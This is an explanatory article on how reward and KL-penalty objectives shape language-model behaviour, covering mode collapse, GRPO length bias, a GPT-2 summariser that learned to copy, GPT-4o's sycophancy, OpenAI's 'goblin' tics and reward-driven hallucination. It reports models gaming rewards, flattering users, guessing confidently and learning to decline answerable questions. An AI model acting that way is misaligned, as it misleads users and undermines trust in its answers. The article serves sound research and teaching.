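In mode collapse, a model puts nearly all its probability on a few answers even though others are as good. Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that if the starting model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimal model p*, which therefore cannot collapse. p* does give every answer some probability, but that probability can be extremely small. GX-Chen and colleagues note that developers commonly set β, the weight of the KL penalty, to 0.001. A reward gap of 0.1 then multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits, so the other answer will almost never appear.

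Equal rewards cause a different problem. A verifier usually gives every right answer a reward of 1, so the optimum keeps whatever preference the starting model had among right answers. If a base model solves a problem by one method 99 times as often as by another, so does the optimum, and lowering β doesn't change that ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing the direction of the penalty changes the formula for the optimum but still leaves equally rewarded answers at their starting odds.

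In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to write a random number, either 1 or 2. The model earned a reward of 1 for writing either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. In nearly all the runs, it learned the format. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, it also ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model favoured.

The formula explains why 1 stayed ahead, but not why 2 disappeared or why a few runs settled on 2. The runs lost more variety than the optimum requires. One likely reason is that a weak penalty does little to prevent this. Suppose the starting model wrote both numbers equally often and β is 0.01. Dropping one of them then lowers J by β ln 2, or about 0.007, compared with a reward of 1 for a valid answer. Random differences between batches could easily outweigh that.

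The gradient of the average reward also favours whichever right answer is already more common. The slope for each answer's score is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward. Suppose two right answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and wrong answers have the remaining 0.1. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the mean reward is 0.9 and the slopes for the two right answers are 0.06 and 0.03, so the more common answer's lead grows until no wrong answers remain. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes this effect to the average reward itself, and describes the KL penalty as opposing the pressure without removing it.

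### How much variety do models lose?

The size of the loss depends on the measure. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on requests from real users, with a reward model as the judge, and tested it on open-ended questions. They compared GRPO with their own remedy, called MARA, which raises the reward of good answers that the starting model rarely gives. For each answer y above a quality threshold, the new reward is

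R(z) + β [ln p₀(z) − ln p₀(y)]

where z is the good answer that the starting model finds most probable. In the example with A and B, B would earn an extra 0.07 at β = 0.1, which doubles its odds and so makes it exactly as probable as A. The table gives rewards from a second reward model that played no part in training, and three measures of variety. The two MARA rows differ in the direction of the KL penalty.

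| Training | Reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

GRPO reduced the variety of meaning by about an eighth, while the wording became more varied and the number of distinct answers hardly changed. MARA earned higher rewards but did not restore the variety of meaning. Its gain in distinct answers is uncertain, since each figure for distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25. MARA did much better on the task with two numbers, where the formula applies most directly, and in many runs the model wrote 1 and 2 about equally often.

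In mathematics and programming, researchers usually measure variety by giving a model several attempts at each problem. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that training with a verifier often improves accuracy on a single attempt but lowers the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts. Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each of ten problems 30% of the time. With eight attempts per problem, it will solve about 94% of them at least once. If training produces a model that always solves five of the problems and never solves the other five, accuracy on a single attempt rises to 50%, but the share solved within eight attempts falls to 50%.

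### Remedies, and the case for narrowing

Several recent methods change the target so that good answers share the probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each answer's reward by the answer's current probability. Rare answers then count for more when they occur, and at the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. Two right answers would each get half the probability. But an answer with a reward of 0.5 would also be half as likely as one with a reward of 1, which a developer wouldn't want if the first answer is mediocre.

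*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) treats forward KL as the ideal solution. Minimising it directly would require samples from the ideal distribution, which are unavailable, so the method approximates it within each group of answers the model writes. It converts the group's rewards into target probabilities, giving every answer some probability and better answers more, and adds a term to the GRPO loss that pulls the model towards these targets. This can even out the probabilities of answers the model already gives, but it can't supply an answer that is missing from the group.

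Methods that preserve variety usually give up some quality. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) trains a model to approximate a target distribution that contains only answers a verifier accepts, using a family of divergences that ranges from forward to reverse KL. With divergences closer to forward KL, the model keeps more of its original variety but is less precise, because it also leaves some probability on poor answers.

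Some narrowing is also intended. If a base model spreads its probability evenly over 100 answers and half of them are wrong, removing the wrong ones lowers the entropy from 4.61 to 3.91 nats. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites earlier findings that training a model to concentrate on one peak of a distribution often works better than training it to cover every peak, and proposes a way to strengthen that concentration. Korbak and colleagues concede that a person who wants a translation or a summary may need only the best one, but they argue that a full distribution lets developers measure a model's uncertainty and that a model's most probable output is often poor.

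These arguments justify removing bad answers but not losing one of two equally good ones, as happened in the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, where the collapse earned no extra reward. The loss may also matter later in the same training run, because a reward can reinforce only answers the model still produces.

### Why GRPO can make wrong answers longer

A small detail of the training formula can also give a model a habit. An answer's log probability is a sum over its tokens, so training to raise the average reward should weight every token by its answer's advantage. The original GRPO instead averages over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers in the group, so each token in an answer with advantage A and length L has a weight of A / L.

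In an earlier example, two of eight answers were right, so each right answer had an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one had −0.58. The table shows the effect of dividing by length.

| Answer | Length in tokens | Weight per token without division | Weight per token with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 100 | 1.73 | 0.0173 |
| Right, long | 1,000 | 1.73 | 0.0017 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −0.58 | −0.0058 |
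| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −0.58 | −0.0006 |

When training divides each answer's loss by its length, it reinforces right answers and discourages wrong ones more strongly when they are short. A model that often fails can therefore reduce the penalty by writing longer wrong answers, even though the reward does not depend on length.

Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) while examining DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose answers grew steadily longer during training. Many people had taken the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant instead of the answer's length. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or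 almost never solves. With the division, a problem with one right answer in a group of eight counts about 1.5 times as much as a problem with four.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both as the rewards rose, so GRPO's bias does not explain all of the growth. But under GRPO, answers kept growing after the rewards had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. On five mathematics tests, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy did not fall.

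Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO programs they examined, although the published formula for PPO, an older training method, does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where dividing by length is harmless because every passage has the same length.

Later papers disagree about how much the bias matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also finds the bias, and reports that a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little influence in GRPO because the effects of right and wrong answers roughly balance within each step. The paper finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that limits updates by the probability of the whole answer.

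In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), two models' wrong answers on one set of mathematics problems averaged more than 6,000 tokens, and their right answers fewer than 3,000. Hard problems could account for much of this difference, because they lead to both longer attempts and more mistakes, so long wrong answers alone are not evidence of the bias. The comparison by Liu and colleagues is better evidence, because they changed the training formula and kept the model and problems the same.

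### A summariser that learned to copy

A reward can also produce a habit because people's ratings differ from what the developers intended. The OpenAI project with the flipped sign also trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that raters picked the best of four summaries about 60,000 times for each kind of text. A reward model learned from these choices, and GPT-2 then trained on its scores.

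The resulting model mostly copied from the source. The table gives the percentage of sentences in its summaries that did not appear in the source, and how many of 30 summaries made only claims the source supported. The supervised model had trained on summaries written by people.

| Summaries | New sentences, news | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate, news | Accurate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 91.7% | 96.3% | 6 | 6 |
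| Supervised | 83.6% | 96.9% | 19 | 8 |
| Rewards only | 2.5% | 29.0% | 29 | 26 |
| Supervised, then rewards | 69.6% | 94.0% | 20 | 11 |

Copying was the easiest way to be accurate. OpenAI had told the raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. GPT-2 already copied occasionally, and because those summaries were accurate, the reward made them more common. According to the formula for p*, a modest difference in reward is enough to do this. Ziegler and colleagues scaled the rewards to a standard deviation of 1 and used β = 0.1 for news. If each summary were a single sentence, raising the share of copied summaries from 8.3% to 97.5% would multiply the odds of copying by about 430, and copied summaries would need to score only 0.6 higher than the others for that to happen.

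The starting model mattered too, as the formula predicts. When reward training began from the supervised model, most sentences were still new, but many summaries were wrong, often because the model swapped names or merged sentences that did not belong together. Raters preferred the copying model to this one at least about three-quarters of the time.

Accuracy doesn't fully explain the ratings. Raters preferred the copying model's summaries to those written by people in 84% of comparisons for news and 96% for Reddit, although OpenAI found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the main point. Raters also slightly preferred a program that copied the source's first three sentences to the trained model. OpenAI attributes this to raters wanting to work quickly, since checking whether a summary copies its source is much faster than judging whether it is good. New ratings came in throughout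 training, which made the problem hard to notice and correct in time.

The trained model copied selectively. It began 78% of its news summaries with the article's first three words, but did so only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". GPT-2 already avoided such openings before it was trained on rewards, so this does not show that the reward taught the model to recognise them.

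### Flattery in GPT-4o

User ratings can reward flattery. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. It withdrew the update within days and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described it as "overly flattering or agreeable".

OpenAI meant its GPT-4o update to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI explains that it shapes its models using signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this time it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model came to favour answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

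This explanation fits the way rewards work. A thumbs-up records how a user feels on reading one answer, and a user who wrote a bad business plan may enjoy praise for it long before the plan fails. Even a slight preference for praise can have a large effect. Suppose flattering answers get a thumbs-up 75% of the time and frank ones 70%, and the reward equals this rate. With β = 0.01, the optimum multiplies the odds of flattery by 148. Outsiders cannot confirm this explanation, because the evidence about the cause comes from OpenAI.

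OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and published a fuller review a few days later. As Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) summarises the review, a developer should test a model for personality problems as it would for any other safety risk.

### The goblins

In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced a stranger habit to a specific reward. Its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. Use of both words rose again with GPT-5.4.

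Mentions of "goblin" were concentrated among users who had chosen a ChatGPT personality called Nerdy. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. This was partly due to the personality's instructions, which called for playful language and an enjoyment of the world's strangeness.

OpenAI then audited the rewards by taking answers that models had written during reward training and comparing those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This suggests but does not prove that the reward favored the words themselves, because an answer with a goblin in it may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Training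 would have made goblins more common in either case.

The habit also spread beyond the setting where OpenAI had rewarded it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. This may be because the model uses the same weights in both settings. If an update raises a rare token's score by 1 in every context, softmax multiplies the token's probability by about 2.7, whether it started at one in a thousand or one in a million. The absolute number of mentions would still be far higher with the Nerdy instructions, as OpenAI observed.

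Later training could reinforce the habit. OpenAI reuses some of the answers that its models write during reward training as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Answers with goblins became targets for next-token prediction, and the next model was more likely to mention goblins from the start. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

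OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell. Two thirds of them had come from that personality, so they would have fallen even if the model had not changed. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. In Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model not to mention them.

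## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

Chatbots often answer questions about obscure facts with precise, confident falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

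"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models guess for two reasons. First, fitting a model to text produces false statements even if everything in the text is true, so this problem is separate from the imitation of common myths. Second, later training and testing grade answers as right or wrong, so a guess always scores at least as well as "I don't know".

### Errors from fitting true text

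A model could avoid all falsehoods by always writing "I don't know" or by only reciting its training text. Either model would have a very high cross-entropy loss on new text, though, so the argument has to show that a model makes errors when it fits the text well.

Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with the easier task of judging them. Take a mixture in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can serve as a classifier for this mixture if we count a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. The rate at which the model writes falsehoods then satisfies

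error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. To define δ, add up the probabilities that the model gives to all the accepted statements, do the same with their true probabilities, and take the difference.

To prove the bound, let A be the set of accepted statements, r(A) its true probability and p(A) its probability under the model. Twice the misclassification rate is the probability of the valid statements that the classifier rejects, 1 − r(A), plus the fraction f of falsehoods that it accepts. The model gives each accepted falsehood a probability above 1/|E|, so together they have a probability of at least f. The rejected statements have a total probability of 1 − p(A) under the model, of which at most |V|/|E| belongs to valid ones. The model's error rate is therefore at least f + 1 − p(A) − |V|/|E|, and replacing p(A) with r(A) changes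 this bound by at most δ.

Suppose a model has learned nothing about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability, 1/365, is below that, so the classifier rejects every date. The classifier is wrong about the valid half of the mixture, which makes the misclassification rate 0.5, and δ is zero because it accepts nothing. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 0.997. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 0.997.

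Cross-entropy training keeps δ small. If the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would lower the loss, and δ is the slope of the loss with respect to that scaling. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, because it concerns a single threshold.

Missing facts are only one reason for a high misclassification rate. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although the prompt contained everything it needed. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got the correct answer, one, by spelling the word out.

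### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use a method that originated with Alan Turing to estimate how often a base model will have to guess. The fraction of items that appear exactly once in a random sample estimates the probability that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in a training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthday is not in the text. No pattern connects a person with a date, so a base model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

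The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many other facts are missing from it. The model does not necessarily get the facts that appear once wrong, since it may memorise a date from a single obituary.

The theorem itself includes corrections for chance. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where the singleton rate is the fraction of training examples whose fact appears once, and N is the number of examples. For a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and a δ of zero, this guarantees an error rate of 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million. The bound is nearly as strong as it can be, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is hardly above the singleton rate.

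### Does the bound apply to a model that can decline?

An earlier version of this theorem, by Kalai and Vempala in 2024, did not allow for the answer "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) summarises it informally: a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate roughly equal to the probability of the facts missing from its training text. This does not show that hallucination is inevitable, because the theorem does not cover models that can say "I don't know".

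The 2025 version counts "I don't know" as a valid answer and does not support that conclusion. Suppose 10% of the answers in the training text are "I don't know", and a model always gives that answer. The classifier accepts only "I don't know", so it rejects 90% of the valid half of the mixture and has a misclassification rate of 0.45. But δ is now 0.9, because the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 1 instead of 0.1. The bound is 2 × 0.45 − 0.9 = 0, minus a small term, so a model that never errs satisfies it.

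The bound therefore constrains only models that stay close to the frequencies of their training text, as pretraining makes them do. That text is a poor guide to when a model should decline to answer. People who don't know a stranger's birthday rarely write about it, and a written "I don't know" reflects the writer's knowledge, not the model's.

Later training can break this link. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could use them where they apply, answer "I don't know" to every other question, and never hallucinate. Such a program would be little use as a general assistant, but it shows that the bound does not explain why models still guess after later training.

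### How right-or-wrong marking favours guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and declining earns zero. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, with the rule stated in the question. The developer of the test chooses a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

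p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper lists the cost as 2, which does not fit its formula and would put the threshold at two thirds.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. The table gives the expected score for answering under four penalties.

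| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but saying "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

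*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's blog post accompanying the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, is more accurate, although about three out of four of its answers are wrong. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it would score −51 and the newer model −4. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison shows how the scoring rule affects their ranking but not what made o4-mini guess.

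A reward affects a model more directly than benchmark scores do. A verifier usually applies the same marking scheme at every step of training, whereas benchmark scores affect the model only when developers use them to decide which model or training method to keep.

### GPT-4 before and after reward training

OpenAI reported an early sign of this effect in 2023. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that GPT-4's base model gave to the options A to D closely matched how often those options were right. After reinforcement learning, they matched much less closely. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's two charts of these results as evidence that calibration comes from cross-entropy and that later training can undo it.

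The formula for the optimum under a reward and a KL penalty shows how this can happen. Suppose that, on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, A's average reward is 0.4 higher than B's. With β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of A over B by e⁴, or about 55. A's probability rises to 0.99, although A is still right only 70% of the time. The same sharpening can lead to mode collapse.

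### A reward for accurate confidence

A model can also state its confidence in words, and developers can reward it for doing so accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and used the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is a Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and it then equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

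Without the first term, an answer with probability p of being right would earn at most −p(1 − p) on average. A model could then get the highest possible reward, zero, by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score creates the same problem even if the first term stays. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with a stated confidence of 50%, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than the zero a model would get for the deliberately wrong answer.

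*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues that correctness should have more weight than the confidence term. One reason may be that equal weights give little reward for progress on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer, p, from 1% to 2% adds only 0.0003 to the expected reward, p², compared with 0.01 under right-or-wrong marking.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. The table also gives averages for six sets of questions not used in training. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

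| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the Brier score greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model's calibration error equaled its share of wrong answers on HotpotQA and the other tasks, as it would if the model claimed to be 100% sure of every answer. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is unsurprising, because the model had to state its confidence only in the test, and its reward had never depended on what it stated.

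Right-or-wrong training reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, because the model had been far too confident and its accuracy rose. On the other tasks, accuracy hardly changed and calibration error grew. Asking the trained model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered the error on HotpotQA only to 0.34, so most of the improvement in the last row came from the reward.

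### Rewards for declining to answer

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly how marking affects guessing, by training the same models on the same questions under two different reward schemes. One gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, given retrieved documents, on a set of factual questions called CRAG.

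| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised, on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The first two training methods almost eliminated declining to answer. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-way reward lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points. This is the best evidence that scoring causes guessing, because only the reward differed between the last two rows.

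Wei and colleagues used GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the mean reward of its group. Under the right-or-wrong reward, declining to answer earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, so the model learns nothing from a group with no right answers. Under the three-way reward, declining earns 0. When wrong answers outnumber right ones, the group's mean is below 0, so training makes declining more likely. It makes declining less likely when right answers outnumber wrong ones.

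The three-way reward can also teach a model to decline too often. A model that is right 20% of the time at the start of training earns −0.6 on average by answering, so declining scores better, even on questions it could have learned to solve. Once it answers a question only 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight responses contain only refusals and so provide no training signal that could make it answer more often. *KARL* (2026) reports this kind of collapse with fixed three-way rewards and calls it irreversible. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* presents it as a caveat to the proposals of Kalai and colleagues, and notes that several other research teams have encountered it as an engineering problem. The success of *TruthRL* shows that collapse is not inevitable.

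*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which deals with models that search for information, sets the reward for declining separately for each question. If a model gets a question right with probability p before this training, the reward is 1 − p for declining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Declining then has a higher expected reward than answering only if p is below 0.5. Because p comes from an earlier version of the model, the reward for declining would stay high even after the model had learned to answer, so a second term lowers it when the model declines too often.

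*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for a right answer or an expression of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. A model could get the maximum reward by expressing uncertainty every time, but after training, Qwen3-8B declined only 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 27.5% in GPQA, a set of hard science questions. According to the paper, the model can earn the reward with the least change in behaviour by keeping the answers it is confident about.

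That fits the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, in which equally rewarded answers keep their starting odds relative to each other. Suppose the starting model declines 0.1% of the time. If it gives the right answer 90% of the time, removing the wrong answers raises that to 99.9%. If it gives the right answer only 0.01% of the time, removing the wrong answers leaves it declining 91% of the time. The starting model's probabilities thus prevent the collapse that the reward alone would allow.

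### How often leading models decline

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so declining to answer doesn't lower it. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, so it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly and declined or only partly answered the remaining 10%.

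The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%. Together with its net score, this implies that it answered about 59% of questions correctly, answered 5% wrongly, and refused or partially answered 37%. The equivalent rate for Claude Fable 5.1 was about 69%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, 4%.

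The table shows how the two models would compare under different penalties if their answers stayed the same.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |

A developer who reports accuracy would prefer the first model, while one whose users are harmed by confident mistakes would prefer the second. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis found an even larger gap between accuracy and net score on an older set of questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model at 57% but had a net score of 20, so it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered about 6%.

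### Would new benchmarks be enough?

OpenAI argues that adding a few tests that penalise wrong answers will not help much while hundreds of others reward lucky guesses, and that the main benchmarks must change. Results on AA-Omniscience, one such test, are consistent with this but do not settle it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported a best net score of 4.8 when the test appeared, with only three models above zero. Less than a year later the best score was 54, on a version that left out questions that had become too easy. Models learned more facts in the meantime, which raises the score even if they guess just as often. The most accurate models still answer most of the questions they cannot get right.

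Developers can act before the benchmarks change, since *TruthRL* changed a model's behaviour by changing only its reward. New benchmarks would give developers a stronger commercial reason to change the reward, but would not solve the problem of training a model to decline without collapse. Most of the proposals also assume that each question has one right answer, but a biography may contain thirty true statements and one false one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that grading answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" does not distinguish small errors from large ones.

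### Can a model tell when it is unsure?

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if a model can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. OpenAI is optimistic that models can do this, arguing that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little must estimate whether it has learned enough to answer.

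Good calibration on average is not enough, because a calibrated model may still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The model that Damani and colleagues trained with the Brier score could do so to some extent. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer from HotpotQA, it had stated higher confidence in the right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Results on harder questions are weaker still. On MuSiQue, which requires longer chains of facts, the Llama model that Wei and colleagues trained with the three-way reward answered 15.0% of questions correctly and 15.9% incorrectly, and declined the rest. It had learned something about its limits, because 49% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 26% for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. But its net score was −0.9, slightly below the 0 it would have scored by declining every question.

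Learning to state confidence accurately on one kind of question also carries over imperfectly to others. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question. Only one could be right, so the model's stated confidences should have added up to no more than 1. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA, but they were often higher on unfamiliar kinds of questions because the model expressed high confidence in contradictory answers.

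## What does the objective leave undetermined?

A loss or reward depends only on what a model does with the training examples. Two models that give the same probabilities on those examples get the same score, even if they behave differently on other inputs or respond differently to further training. In the orbit experiments, for example, a model predicted planets' positions almost perfectly without learning Newton's law. Among models with the same score, the one that training produces depends on the architecture, the starting model, the order of the data and the optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights).

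### Two cues that always agree

Suppose a program uses two cues to classify a film review as positive or negative: the word "superb" and a five-star rating. Each cue has a weight. The program adds the weights of the cues it finds and uses softmax to turn the sum into a probability. In the training reviews the two cues always occur together, so the loss depends only on the sum of the two weights.

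The loss then has the same slope with respect to both weights, so every step of gradient descent changes them by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. The table shows the result if training stops when the sum for a review with both cues reaches 4.

| Training | Final weights (word, stars) | Both cues | Word only | Stars only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights start at 0 and 0 | 2, 2 | 98% | 88% | 88% |
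| Weights start at 3 and −1 | 4, 0 | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| Start at 0 and 0, stars count double | 0.8, 1.6 | 98% | 69% | 96% |
| The same, with the Adam optimiser | 1.33, 1.33 | 98% | 79% | 94% |

All four programs have the same loss. In the second, the starting weights make the program ignore the stars. The third records a five-star rating as 2 instead of 1, which doubles both the gradient of the rating's weight and the weight's effect on the output. Adam, a common optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by its recent size, which cancels the doubled gradient but not the doubled effect. The difference between the programs would not show up in training data where the cues agree, however much of it there was.

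### The same loss and different accuracy

Language models can differ in the same way. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models by masked prediction on artificial text. They used artificial text because they could calculate its true probabilities and therefore the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 for sentences from a random grammar. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its activations to identify hidden grammatical categories at two places in the sentence's structure.

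| Model | Pretraining loss | First category | Second category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training meant to spoil later use | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two models had the same architecture and 235 million parameters. The second was also trained with an objective that made its activations less useful for later tasks without changing the loss. In the last row, the classifier received the exact probabilities of the hidden tokens instead of a trained network's activations. It performed worst, although no model could have a lower loss than those probabilities give.

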